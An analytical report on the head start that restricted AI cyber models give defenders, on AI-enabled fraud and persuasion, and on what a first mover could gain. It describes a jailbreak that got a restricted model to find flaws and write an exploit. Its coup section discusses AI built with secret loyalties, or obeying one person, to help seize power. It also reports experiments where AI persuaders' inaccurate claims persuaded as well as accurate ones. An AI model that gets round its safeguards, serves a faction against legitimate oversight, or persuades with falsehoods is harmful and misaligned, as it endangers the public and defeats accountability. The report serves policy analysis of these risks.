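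Small organisations may fail the security checks. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls and phishing-resistant logins. A small hospital could hire a security firm that has access, but the firm needs separate approval to use the models for customers. Anthropic now accepts applications for such services, provided the firm's staff operate the model and review what the customer receives. OpenAI has a partner programme for the same purpose, whose members include IBM, Cisco and Cloudflare, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. These arrangements follow the proposal's advice on utilities, but they help only organisations that can pay for the service.

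### How long is the head start?

In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI probably had such a model sooner. By August, it was delaying Astra because the model had shown critical hacking abilities in tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). But OpenAI restricts its models too, so this did not necessarily end the defenders' head start.

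Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could end defenders' head start. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with the best closed models. The two open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder reports that open models are also much cheaper to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards.

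If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, open models would have matched it between August and November 2026. They may need longer, because Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Adding that lead gives March to June 2027, which falls within Anthropic's range. The estimate is rough because Epoch was unsure how large the jump was.

Six months would be enough to patch most ordinary machines, but US agencies need seven years to modernise half of their worst legacy systems.

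Organisations that join late also get a shorter head start. Suppose attackers get a model equal to Mythos Preview in December 2026. The first Glasswing partners would have had eight months, those who joined in June six, and a company approved in October only two. The October company would also get newer models, for which the head start began more recently, but it would still have to repair the older flaws first.

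### How attackers could catch up early

Every approved defender becomes a target, because an attacker could use a stolen login to reach a model they could not get otherwise. Anthropic requires members to replace the keys their software uses at least every seven days, and normally keeps records of their activity to look for misuse. The model stays on servers that the AI company or a cloud provider controls, so a stolen login is useful only until somebody notices. Theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would be much worse, because nobody could take them back.

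An attacker might also get past the safeguards on a public version. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic says that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but that somebody probably will eventually. For these models, $T_A$ could be the date of the first good jailbreak, even if rivals are still months behind.

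Attackers can use weaker public models to find some of the same flaws as the strongest model, without stealing or jailbreaking anything, so restricting the strongest model does not keep those flaws from them. Restricting it matters more for developing exploits, where Mythos Preview was further ahead of earlier models.

Defenders can also lose their head start by publishing patches. If Mythos finds a flaw and the vendor releases a patch, an attacker without Mythos can use a public model to build an exploit from that patch. Customers who don't install the patch may then be less safe than if nobody had found the flaw. This objection hardly applies where nobody has to publish a patch, as when a cloud company repairs its own servers.

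These problems shorten the head start. They are a better reason to admit more defenders quickly than to release a dangerous model to everybody at once, which would leave defenders with no head start. The 2025 proposal warns of an "offensive overhang", in which strict limits keep a model from most defenders while hostile states build or steal one.

### Who should choose the defenders?

Early access also gives the chosen companies a commercial advantage. A security start-up without the best models may be unable to compete with one of OpenAI's partners, however good its staff are. Axios notes that selective access suits the AI companies too, because they can sell dangerous abilities while keeping them from criminals.

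There is a reasonable case for starting with large companies, because Microsoft can protect far more people by fixing a flaw in Windows than a small company can by fixing its own website. The case is weaker for security firms, since a small firm might use the model as well as a large one. Anthropic's October rules partly address this objection. A small testing firm without the usual industry credentials can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers and can provide evidence of its work.

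A harder question is whether a private company should decide whose hospital or power grid gets protection first. OpenAI says no contract or purchase guarantees access, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that OpenAI's safety framework governs how capable a model is, "not who gets to use it". At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually be best placed to run such work.

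Letting a government decide would make the decision more accountable to that country's voters, but the government may put its own country first. The US government already helps vet applicants for Anthropic's top tier, including any from abroad, and in June 2026 it went much further.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after the two models were released, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using them. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Its older models stayed available.

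The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic later tested how much this had revealed. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same exploit. If so, the order did little to keep these particular abilities from attackers. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and without the government's reasons we cannot tell whether officials knew of something worse.

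Defenders objected quickly. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said the ban shortened the time defenders had to prepare before attackers made full use of such models, and that it could split security teams that include foreign staff.

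On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad. The public had been without Fable 5 for 19 days, about 8% of an eight-month head start, but foreign partners could not have known that the interruption would be so short.

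Anthropic also made concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to future models, along with computing power to test them. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company was preparing to go public, which gave it another reason to avoid a long dispute.

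Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a process with clear rules and technical evidence. This could make access more predictable for American defenders, but would not by itself protect a foreign hospital or power company, because American law could still put American users first. Foreign defenders can keep an open-weight model as a backup that the US government cannot switch off, but it would be several months behind the best closed models, and attackers could download it too.

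## How fast do institutions adapt to AI-made fraud and persuasion?

A bank with early access to the strongest model can fix its software and still lose money because a clerk mistakes a caller for the finance director. Many institutions rely on evidence that used to be hard to fake. A bank may trust a voice, a court may trust a recording, and an election office may trust a scanned identity document. A ministry consulting the public may treat 50,000 differently worded letters as a sign of strong feeling, because 50,000 people once had to write them.

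AI makes it easy to imitate the evidence that institutions rely on, and no software patch can fix this for all of them at once. Each bank has to write new instructions and train its staff. A court may need new rules of evidence, and an election office may be unable to ask voters for more proof until parliament changes the law. A ministry that counts letters from the public can adapt more easily, because it can stop counting them and read them only for their arguments.

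### How much fraud uses AI?

The best official figures come from the United States. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2% of all internet crime complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The category covers cloned voices and fake profiles, identity documents and videos, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

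Distress calls, in which a criminal poses as a relative in trouble, are the best-known kind of voice-clone fraud, but SecureWorld's *FBI* puts losses from them at just over $5 million, a small part of the AI total. Investment scams made up most of that total, at $632 million. Fake job interviews with altered voices or faces cost about $13 million, though that figure may understate the danger, because the fake applicant often wants access to the employer's network more than money.

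iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* explains that the FBI counted complaints that referred to AI. The total therefore depends on what victims noticed or suspected. Someone who never doubted a cloned voice would not mention AI, and the FBI says its figures may be too low. But some victims may blame AI for a skilled human impersonator, or mention it because a fake investment fund claimed to trade with it. Even a correct mention does not show that the fraud would have failed without AI.

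AI-related cases accounted for only about 7% of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams. iTnews takes this as a sign that most victims fail to recognise AI, but the share would also be low if most of these scams did not use it. According to the FBI, most of the cryptocurrency scams are run by criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. These groups could therefore already hold thousands of long conversations cheaply without AI.

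Companies may have more to lose from a single convincing fake. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier and asks for a payment. The FBI received 24,768 complaints about this fraud in 2025, with an average loss of about $123,000. It warns that criminals can use AI to write the emails and clone the executive's voice, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026).

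### How long did it take to replace the magnetic stripe?

Payment cards are one of the few measured cases of institutions replacing a security check that criminals had learned to fake. Criminals could copy a card's magnetic stripe, so it was replaced with a chip that produces a new code for every purchase. Banks had to issue new cards and shops had to buy new terminals, but shops had little reason to buy them while banks covered the fraud losses.

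Britain and the United States dealt with this by shifting liability. From a set date, a shop without a chip terminal had to pay for fraud that the terminal would have prevented. The rollout dates in the table come from University of Cambridge slides (2020), and the American liability date comes from Visa's *EMV Liability Shift*. The British count of tills comes from Security World Market (2007), and the American results come from PYMNTS's *Visa*.

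| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout began | 2003 | 2015 |
| Liability shifted | 1 January 2005 | 1 October 2015 |
| Shops converted | 98% of tills by January 2007 | Almost 70% of storefronts by December 2018 |
| Counterfeit card fraud | Down 95% in 20 years | Down 48% by December 2018 |

Many merchants were not ready by the liability date. In the week after the British shift, fewer than half of the almost 500 outlets surveyed could take chip cards, according to Pinsent Masons' *Most UK retailers missed Chip & PIN deadline*. Nearly all had converted two years later. American shops were slower, although they were installing a technology that Britain had used for a decade. Visa's *Chip technology helped reduce counterfeit fraud by 80 percent* (2019) reports the 80% fall only for merchants that had converted. Fraud across the whole country fell by 48%, which suggests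 that criminals could keep using shops that had not converted, just as attackers can keep exploiting systems that have not been patched.

Fraudsters also moved to remote purchases, where nobody inserts a card. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion between 2015 and 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud increased, though hardly at all as a share of spending. Some of the remote increase would probably have happened anyway as people shopped more online.

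Britain had seen the same thing earlier. Its losses from card and banking fraud fell from £505 million in 2004 to £440 million in 2005, then rose to £677 million in 2008, according to the Cambridge slides. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, says chips nearly eliminated counterfeit cards, but that criminals now trick customers into revealing the one-time codes that protect online purchases. A convincing AI voice could make it easier to trick customers this way.

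### Making banks repay the victims

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the criminal persuades the customer to send the money. A chip or password offers little protection, because the real customer is making the payment. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Firms can refuse to reimburse customers who were not careful enough, unless those customers are vulnerable.

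The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) took about three years to go from a consultation paper on these scams in 2021 to a settled rule in December 2023. The PSR first planned a refund limit of £415,000 but reduced it after parts of the banking industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The lower limit still covers more than 99% of eligible claims.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that firms repaid rose from 54% to 65%. Fraud fell most at the firms that had had the most of it, as one would expect if the threat of having to repay losses made firms try harder to prevent them. But the rule applied to every firm at once, so there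 was no comparison group.

Phoebe Seers of Reuters reports UK Finance figures that seem to contradict this. APP losses rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. Frontier Economics explains that UK Finance dates a scam by when the bank closed the claim, while Frontier's study uses the date of the scam itself. Victims of investment fraud can take a long time to realise what has happened, so many of the claims closed in 2025 probably concern scams from before the rule. This delay also makes it too early to know whether the rule has reduced investment fraud.

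Some of the fraud may also have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover, much as fraud moved after chip cards were introduced. The rule excludes international payments and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and losses to international scams rose by £39 million a year. If the rule caused all of that increase, its yearly effect would be between a net cost of £4 million and a net benefit of £8 million. That range accounts for what firms spent on prevention and the likely fall in scams that victims have yet to report. Frontier Economics thinks the true benefit is larger, because AI would probably have increased fraud without the rule, but it could not measure this.

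One objection to reimbursement is that customers will become careless if they expect their money back. Frontier Economics found no evidence that this had affected the level of fraud, but only 24% of consumers knew about the rule. Another objection is that banks now pay for fraud that begins on social media. In its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), UK Finance asks the communications regulator to put the strongest duties on the largest platforms.

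### AI against champion debaters

Persuasion is harder to regulate than payments, because changing someone's mind is usually legal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June 2026, reports four experiments testing whether AI is more persuasive than skilled people. The researchers work mainly at the University of Oxford and AISI, the British body that also tests AI on simulated networks. The 6,923 paid online participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI.

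In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
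|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

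AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to roughly human length and speed, AI did no better than the coached debaters. Forum operators could therefore weaken AI persuaders by limiting the length and frequency of posts, although even a slowed-down AI would match a champion debater at very little cost. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

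In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by about 21p and professional canvassers by about 7p.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September, typically ten months after the conversation, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

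### From a paid conversation to a vote

These participants were paid to read what the other side wrote, but most voters can ignore a campaign's message or stop replying after one line. Voters also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns, and many have supported the same party for years. The study measured opinions on policies, not choices between candidates, so a 13-point shift on its scale does not mean that 13% of voters would switch.

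The effect on an election depends heavily on how many voters a campaign can reach. Let $r$ be the share of voters who have such a conversation and $c$ the share of those who switch from one of two candidates to the other. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by

$$2rc .$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign reaches 2% of voters and 5% of those switch. The margin would move by 0.2 percentage points, though we cannot infer $c$ from the experiments. A shift that small would rarely matter, but it could decide a very close race. If both campaigns used equally good AI, their effects might largely cancel out, so the advantage would be greatest for a campaign that had such AI first.

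### Delay, a second channel and a human check

Institutions that have to agree on a new standard are much slower than companies installing a patch. Chip cards took Britain about four years and the reimbursement rule about three, compared with the median of 43 days that Verizon reports for fixing an exploited flaw. That is closer to how long governments take to replace old computers. But a single company can protect itself in an afternoon by telling staff to ring the finance director back on a known number before sending any large payment.

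The second channel helps because the criminal has to defeat both checks. Suppose a cloned voice fools the clerk 20% of the time, and the criminal can intercept the return call 2% of the time. If the two events are independent, the fraud succeeds in 0.4% of attempts. They may not be independent if the criminal has broken into the company's phone system and changed the number in its directory, so institutions still need secure software.

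A bank can also hold a suspicious payment for a day, whereas a web server cannot delay every request that long. If half of all victims realise their mistake within a day, the hold could save that half. It would do little for someone who takes six months to realise that an investment fund is fake. Human checks are also limited by volume, because a person can telephone the senders of ten suspicious letters but not of 50,000.

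Institutions can also often undo the damage. A bank may recover a transfer if the victim reports it quickly, a court can overturn a judgment that relied on a forged document, and a ministry can reopen a consultation. Damage from software breaches is harder to undo, since nobody can make stolen medical records private again.

Reversing payments is only a partial remedy for fraud. More than half of the losses in the FBI's report involved cryptocurrency, where no bank can cancel the payment. When a British bank reimburses a customer, the criminal usually keeps the money, so fraud stays just as profitable unless the cost of reimbursement leads banks to block more of it.

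### When the decision cannot be undone

A recount only corrects counting mistakes, so it cannot undo the effect of a fake recording on how people voted. Because the ballot is secret, officials also cannot identify the affected voters and ask them to vote again. In a close election, nobody may ever know whether the fake changed the result. Polls close on a fixed day, so a fake released the night before leaves almost no time to answer it.

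A court can sometimes order a new election. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence reports of a covert online campaign for the leading candidate. Romanians voted again in May 2025. The court did not have to show how many votes the campaign had changed, and many people saw the annulment itself as an attack on democracy. If courts annulled elections readily, someone who expected to lose could plant a fake to get the result thrown out.

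People who receive orders in a crisis have even less time to check them. In March 2022, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. It was crude, and Zelensky quickly answered it with a real one. A better fake, sent while an attacker was blocking the president's real messages, might have led some units to surrender before they learned the truth. Someone trying to seize power could use a false order in the same way.

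Armed forces can require codes for their most serious orders, so that a familiar voice is not enough to authorise them. But a unit that refuses every order it cannot confirm may fail to act on a real one when its communications are down. A bank can usually hold a genuine payment for a day and cause only inconvenience, but a commander under attack may not have that long.

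## What could a first mover gain while defences lag?

An attacker who can break into thousands of networks before their owners harden them could gain much more than someone who forges an order, which may mislead one army unit for an hour. How much the attacker gains depends on who they are and what they want.

A criminal group mostly wants money. An intelligence agency wants secrets and access it can keep for years, and a government preparing for war wants to be able to stop an enemy's trains or telephones at a time it chooses. An AI company has each new model before anyone else and may know of thousands of unfixed flaws, though using them to break into systems would be illegal. A faction, meaning a small group inside a government or company that acts without authority, might use such a model to seize power, but it would have to hide its plans from colleagues.

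| Gain | Who could use it best | Does it outlast the attackers' lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Criminals | Yes, unless the police or a bank recover it |
| Secrets | Intelligence agencies | Yes, until the information is out of date |
| Hidden access | States | Often, until the owner finds the intruder |
| A stolen AI model | States and rival AI companies | Yes, until newer models overtake it |
| Disruption | Armed forces | Usually only until the victim repairs the damage |
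| Coercion | States and criminals | Only while the victim believes the attacker can still strike |
| Political power | A faction, or a state's leaders | Possibly, if the group can hold on to it |

### Access that survives the patch

A patch fixes the flaw that let an intruder in, but it doesn't remove the intruder. If they have copied the administrators' passwords, they can keep logging in as an administrator.

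The best-documented case is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States and its allies link to the Chinese state. According to CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), the group broke into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, including Guam, a Pacific island with large American military bases. The hackers typically got in through a flaw in a router, firewall or similar device, then stole passwords and used the network's own tools, which made them hard to distinguish from staff. They kept access to some networks for at least five years. They also returned to steal new passwords, and at one organisation they probably copied the password database from three servers over four years.

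The American agencies judged with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt equipment in a crisis or war. The hackers' choice of targets didn't fit ordinary spying, and once they had the passwords they did little except study the network. In one confirmed case they had reached a control system and were in a position to reach a second. This is strong evidence that they were preparing access in advance, but their purpose is an inference, since China denies involvement and the advisory describes no case of the hackers switching anything off.

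Volt Typhoon didn't need advanced AI, and its members typed many of their commands by hand. But a state with a lead in AI might plant the same kind of access in far more networks. Suppose it gets into 1,000, and each year the owners find and remove a third of the remaining intrusions. After five years, about 130 would still be in place, even if every owner had patched the original flaw within months. The number could fall much faster if defenders learn the intruder's habits in one network and look for them in the others, as the advisory was meant to help them do.

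Stolen information can stay useful after the victim has removed the intruder. For example, a spy agency that has copied a list of informants can still use it after the victim patches its systems. CISA (2025) and its partners describe Chinese state groups keeping long-term access to networks around the world to supply a global espionage system.

AI models could make such thefts worse. Lohn imagines a government training a model on classified documents that it used to keep in separate compartments. Stealing that model would be much like stealing all the documents. A thief could also use a stolen model to find more flaws and so prolong the lead. But the thief would need enough computing power to run the model, and would have only the version they stole. Open models have recently been four to seven months behind the best closed ones, so stealing a closed model soon after its release might give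 the thief its abilities about half a year before open models caught up.

Advance access may also matter less as AI improves. Lohn points out that if an AI agent could break in reliably within hours, a state would have less need to prepare sabotage years ahead, although its spies would still want continued access.

### When to use a capability that may not last

A government that knows a secret way into an enemy's network has to decide when to use it. If it attacks now, the enemy may discover the flaw and fix it. If it waits, somebody may fix the flaw anyway. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, turned this choice into a model with four main terms:

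- The stakes, $s$, are what the attacker would gain by using the capability now. The attacker knows today's stakes but only the odds of future ones.
- Stealth, $S$, is the probability that the capability will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence, $P$, is the probability that it will still work next year if the attacker does not use it.
- The threshold, $T$, is the lowest level of stakes at which the attacker chooses to use it.

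Let $G(T)$ be the average gain from a use, and let $w$ be the present worth of a gain of 1 next year. The value of the capability is then

$$V=\Pr(s\ge T)\,[G(T)+wSV]+[1-\Pr(s\ge T)]\,wPV .$$

The first part covers years in which the stakes are high enough. The attacker then takes the gain and may still have the capability afterwards. The second part covers years in which the attacker waits. Solving for $V$ gives

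$$V=\frac{\Pr(s\ge T)\,G(T)}{1-wP+\Pr(s\ge T)\,w(P-S)} .$$

In Axelrod and Iliev's example, a die roll sets the stakes each year, from 1 for a quiet year to 6 for something like a war. Using the capability halves its chance of survival, so $S=P/2$. With $w=0.9$, the table compares a target that patches slowly ($P=0.9$) with one that patches fast ($P=0.3$).

| The attacker strikes when the stakes are at least | Value, slow patching | Value, fast patching |
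|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.88 | **4.05** |
| 2 | 6.32 | 3.96 |
| 3 | **6.52** | 3.66 |
| 4 | 6.37 | 3.13 |
| 5 | 5.64 | 2.37 |
| 6 | 3.88 | 1.33 |

An attacker does best to wait out years in which the die shows 1 or 2 if the target patches slowly, but to strike at the first opportunity, even in the quietest year, if it patches quickly. Faster patching makes the capability about 38% less valuable but also more likely to be used early.

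The effect is larger if rare crises matter much more than ordinary years. With stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the same formula gives a best threshold of 16 for slow patching and 2 for fast patching, so the attacker strikes in two years out of six when patching is slow and in five when it is fast. For a criminal who sells stolen card numbers, the stakes are much the same every year, so Axelrod and Iliev expect criminals to use a capability as soon as they can and for as long as they can.

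High persistence used to be realistic. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied about 200 zero-day exploits and found that they stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. If the risk of discovery were constant, this would mean a persistence of about 0.87. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The exploits came from a single private source, so they may not be typical.

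An attack that needs several flaws at once is more fragile. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, used four zero-days. If each had an independent 87% chance of lasting another year, the chance of all four lasting would be only 57%.

AI is probably reducing persistence, the chance that an exploit held in reserve will still work later. RAND estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of a stock of zero-days within a year. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel had a much higher overlap with other searchers' findings, about 43%, though few programs attract as many searchers. Axelrod and Iliev predicted that more searching would lead attackers to use their exploits sooner. There is no public sign of this so far, as the number of flaws known to be exploited has barely risen, but that count would miss secret use.

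The prediction may also fail for attackers who can easily replace what they lose. Lohn notes that an attacker who can make new tools when needed has less reason to worry that the old ones will expire. The decision when to attack then depends on how long the attacker expects to stay ahead overall. A state that expects to have the best model next year can wait, but one that expects its rivals' defences to catch up by spring has a reason to act before then.

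### Windows of opportunity and war

Political scientists have studied the same temptation in ordinary wars. Stephen Van Evera argues in *Causes of War* (1999) that war is more likely when a state expects its relative power to decline. He distinguishes a window of opportunity (a fading chance to attack) from a window of vulnerability (a growing weakness). Japan faced both in 1941, when an American embargo was draining its oil reserves and the United States was building a much larger navy. Japan's leaders therefore thought waiting would make a war harder to win.

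Axelrod and Iliev's model suggests that if a state expects its cyber lead to disappear within a year, the lead's persistence is low, so a smaller dispute may be enough to make an attack seem worthwhile. The state that is behind may want to strike before its rival uses the lead.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is mainly about the second danger. It argues that a state that saw a rival approaching AI-based dominance might sabotage the rival's AI projects or attack its data centres. It cites as a precedent that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Leaders can decide that war would be worse than losing the chance to stop a rival.

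Windows of opportunity in cyber conflict are also hard to see. A government can count an enemy's ships in satellite photographs, but it can't easily tell how many of the enemy's computers still have a particular flaw. It might start a war because it overestimates its lead, or fail to notice a real opportunity. Van Evera gives such misjudgements a large role and thinks states often see windows that aren't there.

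Lennart Maschmeyer, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, says that if defenders' AI learns to recognise a group's methods after one operation, the group may be tempted to put everything into a single massive attack while those methods still work. He thinks this would be risky because attackers have to trade off speed, intensity and control, so a fast and very damaging attack is the most likely to spread to unintended targets.

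### How a small group might turn a lead into power

Seizing power illegally normally requires many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. An elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed in three days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. It describes three dangers. The head of an institution could have an AI workforce loyal to one person. Somebody could build AI systems with secret loyalties. Or a few people could have sole access to powerful abilities, including weapons design, strategic planning and cyber offence. A temporary cyber lead matters most for the third danger.

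Hendrycks and colleagues explain how such a lead might grow. They imagine an AI system that does excellent research at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times to design its successors. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year, and whoever started first could stay ahead for years.

Put together, the two arguments give a chain with six steps:

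| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| 1. A small group controls an AI model far better at breaking into systems than anything its opponents have | Partial. AI companies have new models before the public, but several companies are close together |
| 2. The group gains hidden access to many important networks before their owners harden them | Good for states, mostly without AI |
| 3. It steals or sabotages its rivals' AI, and its lead grows | Spying on companies is common. A lead that grows this way is conjecture |
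| 4. It disables its opponents' communications, infrastructure or weapons at a chosen moment | Some, on a small scale and usually for hours or days |
| 5. AI systems do the work of officials and soldiers who would refuse to help | Conjecture |
| 6. The group stays in control after its opponents recover | Ordinary coups have sometimes succeeded. Success through AI is conjecture |

Success at one step would make the next easier, which is the best reason to take the chain seriously. If each of the six steps had an independent 50% chance, the whole chain would succeed less than 2% of the time. If the first step had a 50% chance and each later step had an 80% chance once the previous one had worked, the whole chain would succeed about 16% of the time. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real ones.

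The fourth step is also plausible, because Pentagon testers used simple tools to take control of weapons in development. The group might only need to silence the few organisations that could stop it, and only for one crucial day.

A faction that already controls part of the state may not need the cyber lead. A president whose army depends on AI systems built to obey the president could simply give those systems an order. Better patching would therefore do little against the first danger Forethought describes. It would do more against outsiders, such as a group inside an AI company that has a powerful model but no soldiers.

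### How much damage have real attacks done?

The first evidence against a decisive lead is the track record of the fourth step. The table's figures for Stuxnet and Saudi Aramco come from Axelrod and Iliev.

| Attack | Immediate effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered 2010 | Disabled about 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges | Repairs took about two months, and the programme lost perhaps six |
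| Saudi Aramco, an oil company, 2012 | Spread to 30,000 workstations | Four days of cleaning up |
| Ukrainian power companies, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | Up to six hours |
| Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, December 2023 | About 24 million customers lost service | About a week |

In the two Ukrainian cases, the attackers had been inside the networks for more than six months, but the power companies recovered quickly because staff could go to the substations and work the switches by hand. The Kyivstar attack was much larger, but Ukraine's security service said it had little effect on the armed forces, which did not depend on commercial operators. The military effect of the attack on the Viasat satellite network is disputed, because Ukraine's forces did use that network. Victor Zhora first called it a "really huge loss in communications" but later played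 down the damage. Lohn thinks the rather limited role of cyberattacks in the invasion of Ukraine gives some support to the view that they offer attackers less than many people had believed.

The record may understate what such attacks can do, because states keep quiet about successful spying and Ukraine had years of practice defending itself against Russian hackers before the invasion. Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, an interview with a cyber conflict researcher at ETH Zurich, suggests the record could also overstate it. Past cyber operations often turn out to have been messier and less successful than press reports implied.

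Each of the four attacks also hit only one company or site, or a few at once. AI could let one group attack hundreds at the same time, and the victims would then compete for the same engineers. If 50 repair crews can each restore one substation a day, they need one day for 30 substations but 20 days for 1,000. No attack has tested this, so past short recoveries are weaker evidence about how quickly a whole country would recover from an AI-assisted attack.

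### How often can an attacker use the same weapon?

In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets argues that cyberweapons can cause harm only temporarily, and that this may explain why states use them less than spying tools. This is compatible with the long lifetimes RAND found for secret flaws. A flaw can stay secret for seven years while the weapon built on it stops working after seven months, because the attacker also needs access to the target and code that suits the target's equipment. If the target replaces its control system, the attacker may have to start again.

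Smeets thinks the short lifetimes of cyberweapons help great powers, presumably because they have the resources to keep replacing them. A small faction would find this harder, unless it could use an AI model to make the replacements.

But attackers can often use a weapon more than once. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* points out that the first victim has to notice the attack, work out which flaw it used, and create and install a patch. Until then, the attacker can strike other targets, or the same one again. When organisations take months to install patches, a first mover could run a whole campaign with one flaw.

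### Threats that lose their force

To coerce another government, an attacker has to convince it that the attack would work. The attacker could reveal some of its access, but the victim could then find that access and shut it down. Lohn therefore lists as a feature of cyber conflict that advantage comes from using a capability rather than having it, unlike nuclear missiles, which can deter without being launched. He thinks the point is somewhat overstated, because governments already take account of which countries have skilled hackers. AI may weaken the point further, since a government could test its own networks with a model like its rival's and see how badly it would fare in an attack.

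Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the problem with a case from trade. In September 2010, while Japan was holding the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, China stopped exporting rare earths, which electronics makers need. Japan released him within three days. Importing countries then began investing in other sources, and Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China had used up a powerful weapon on a minor dispute.

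China still dominated the supply of rare earths in 2025, when it restricted exports again during a trade dispute with the United States and soon forced some foreign carmakers to cut production. Importers had known about their dependence on China for 15 years without ending it. A threat against computer systems could likewise stay effective after the victim learns of the danger, if replacing those systems takes a decade.

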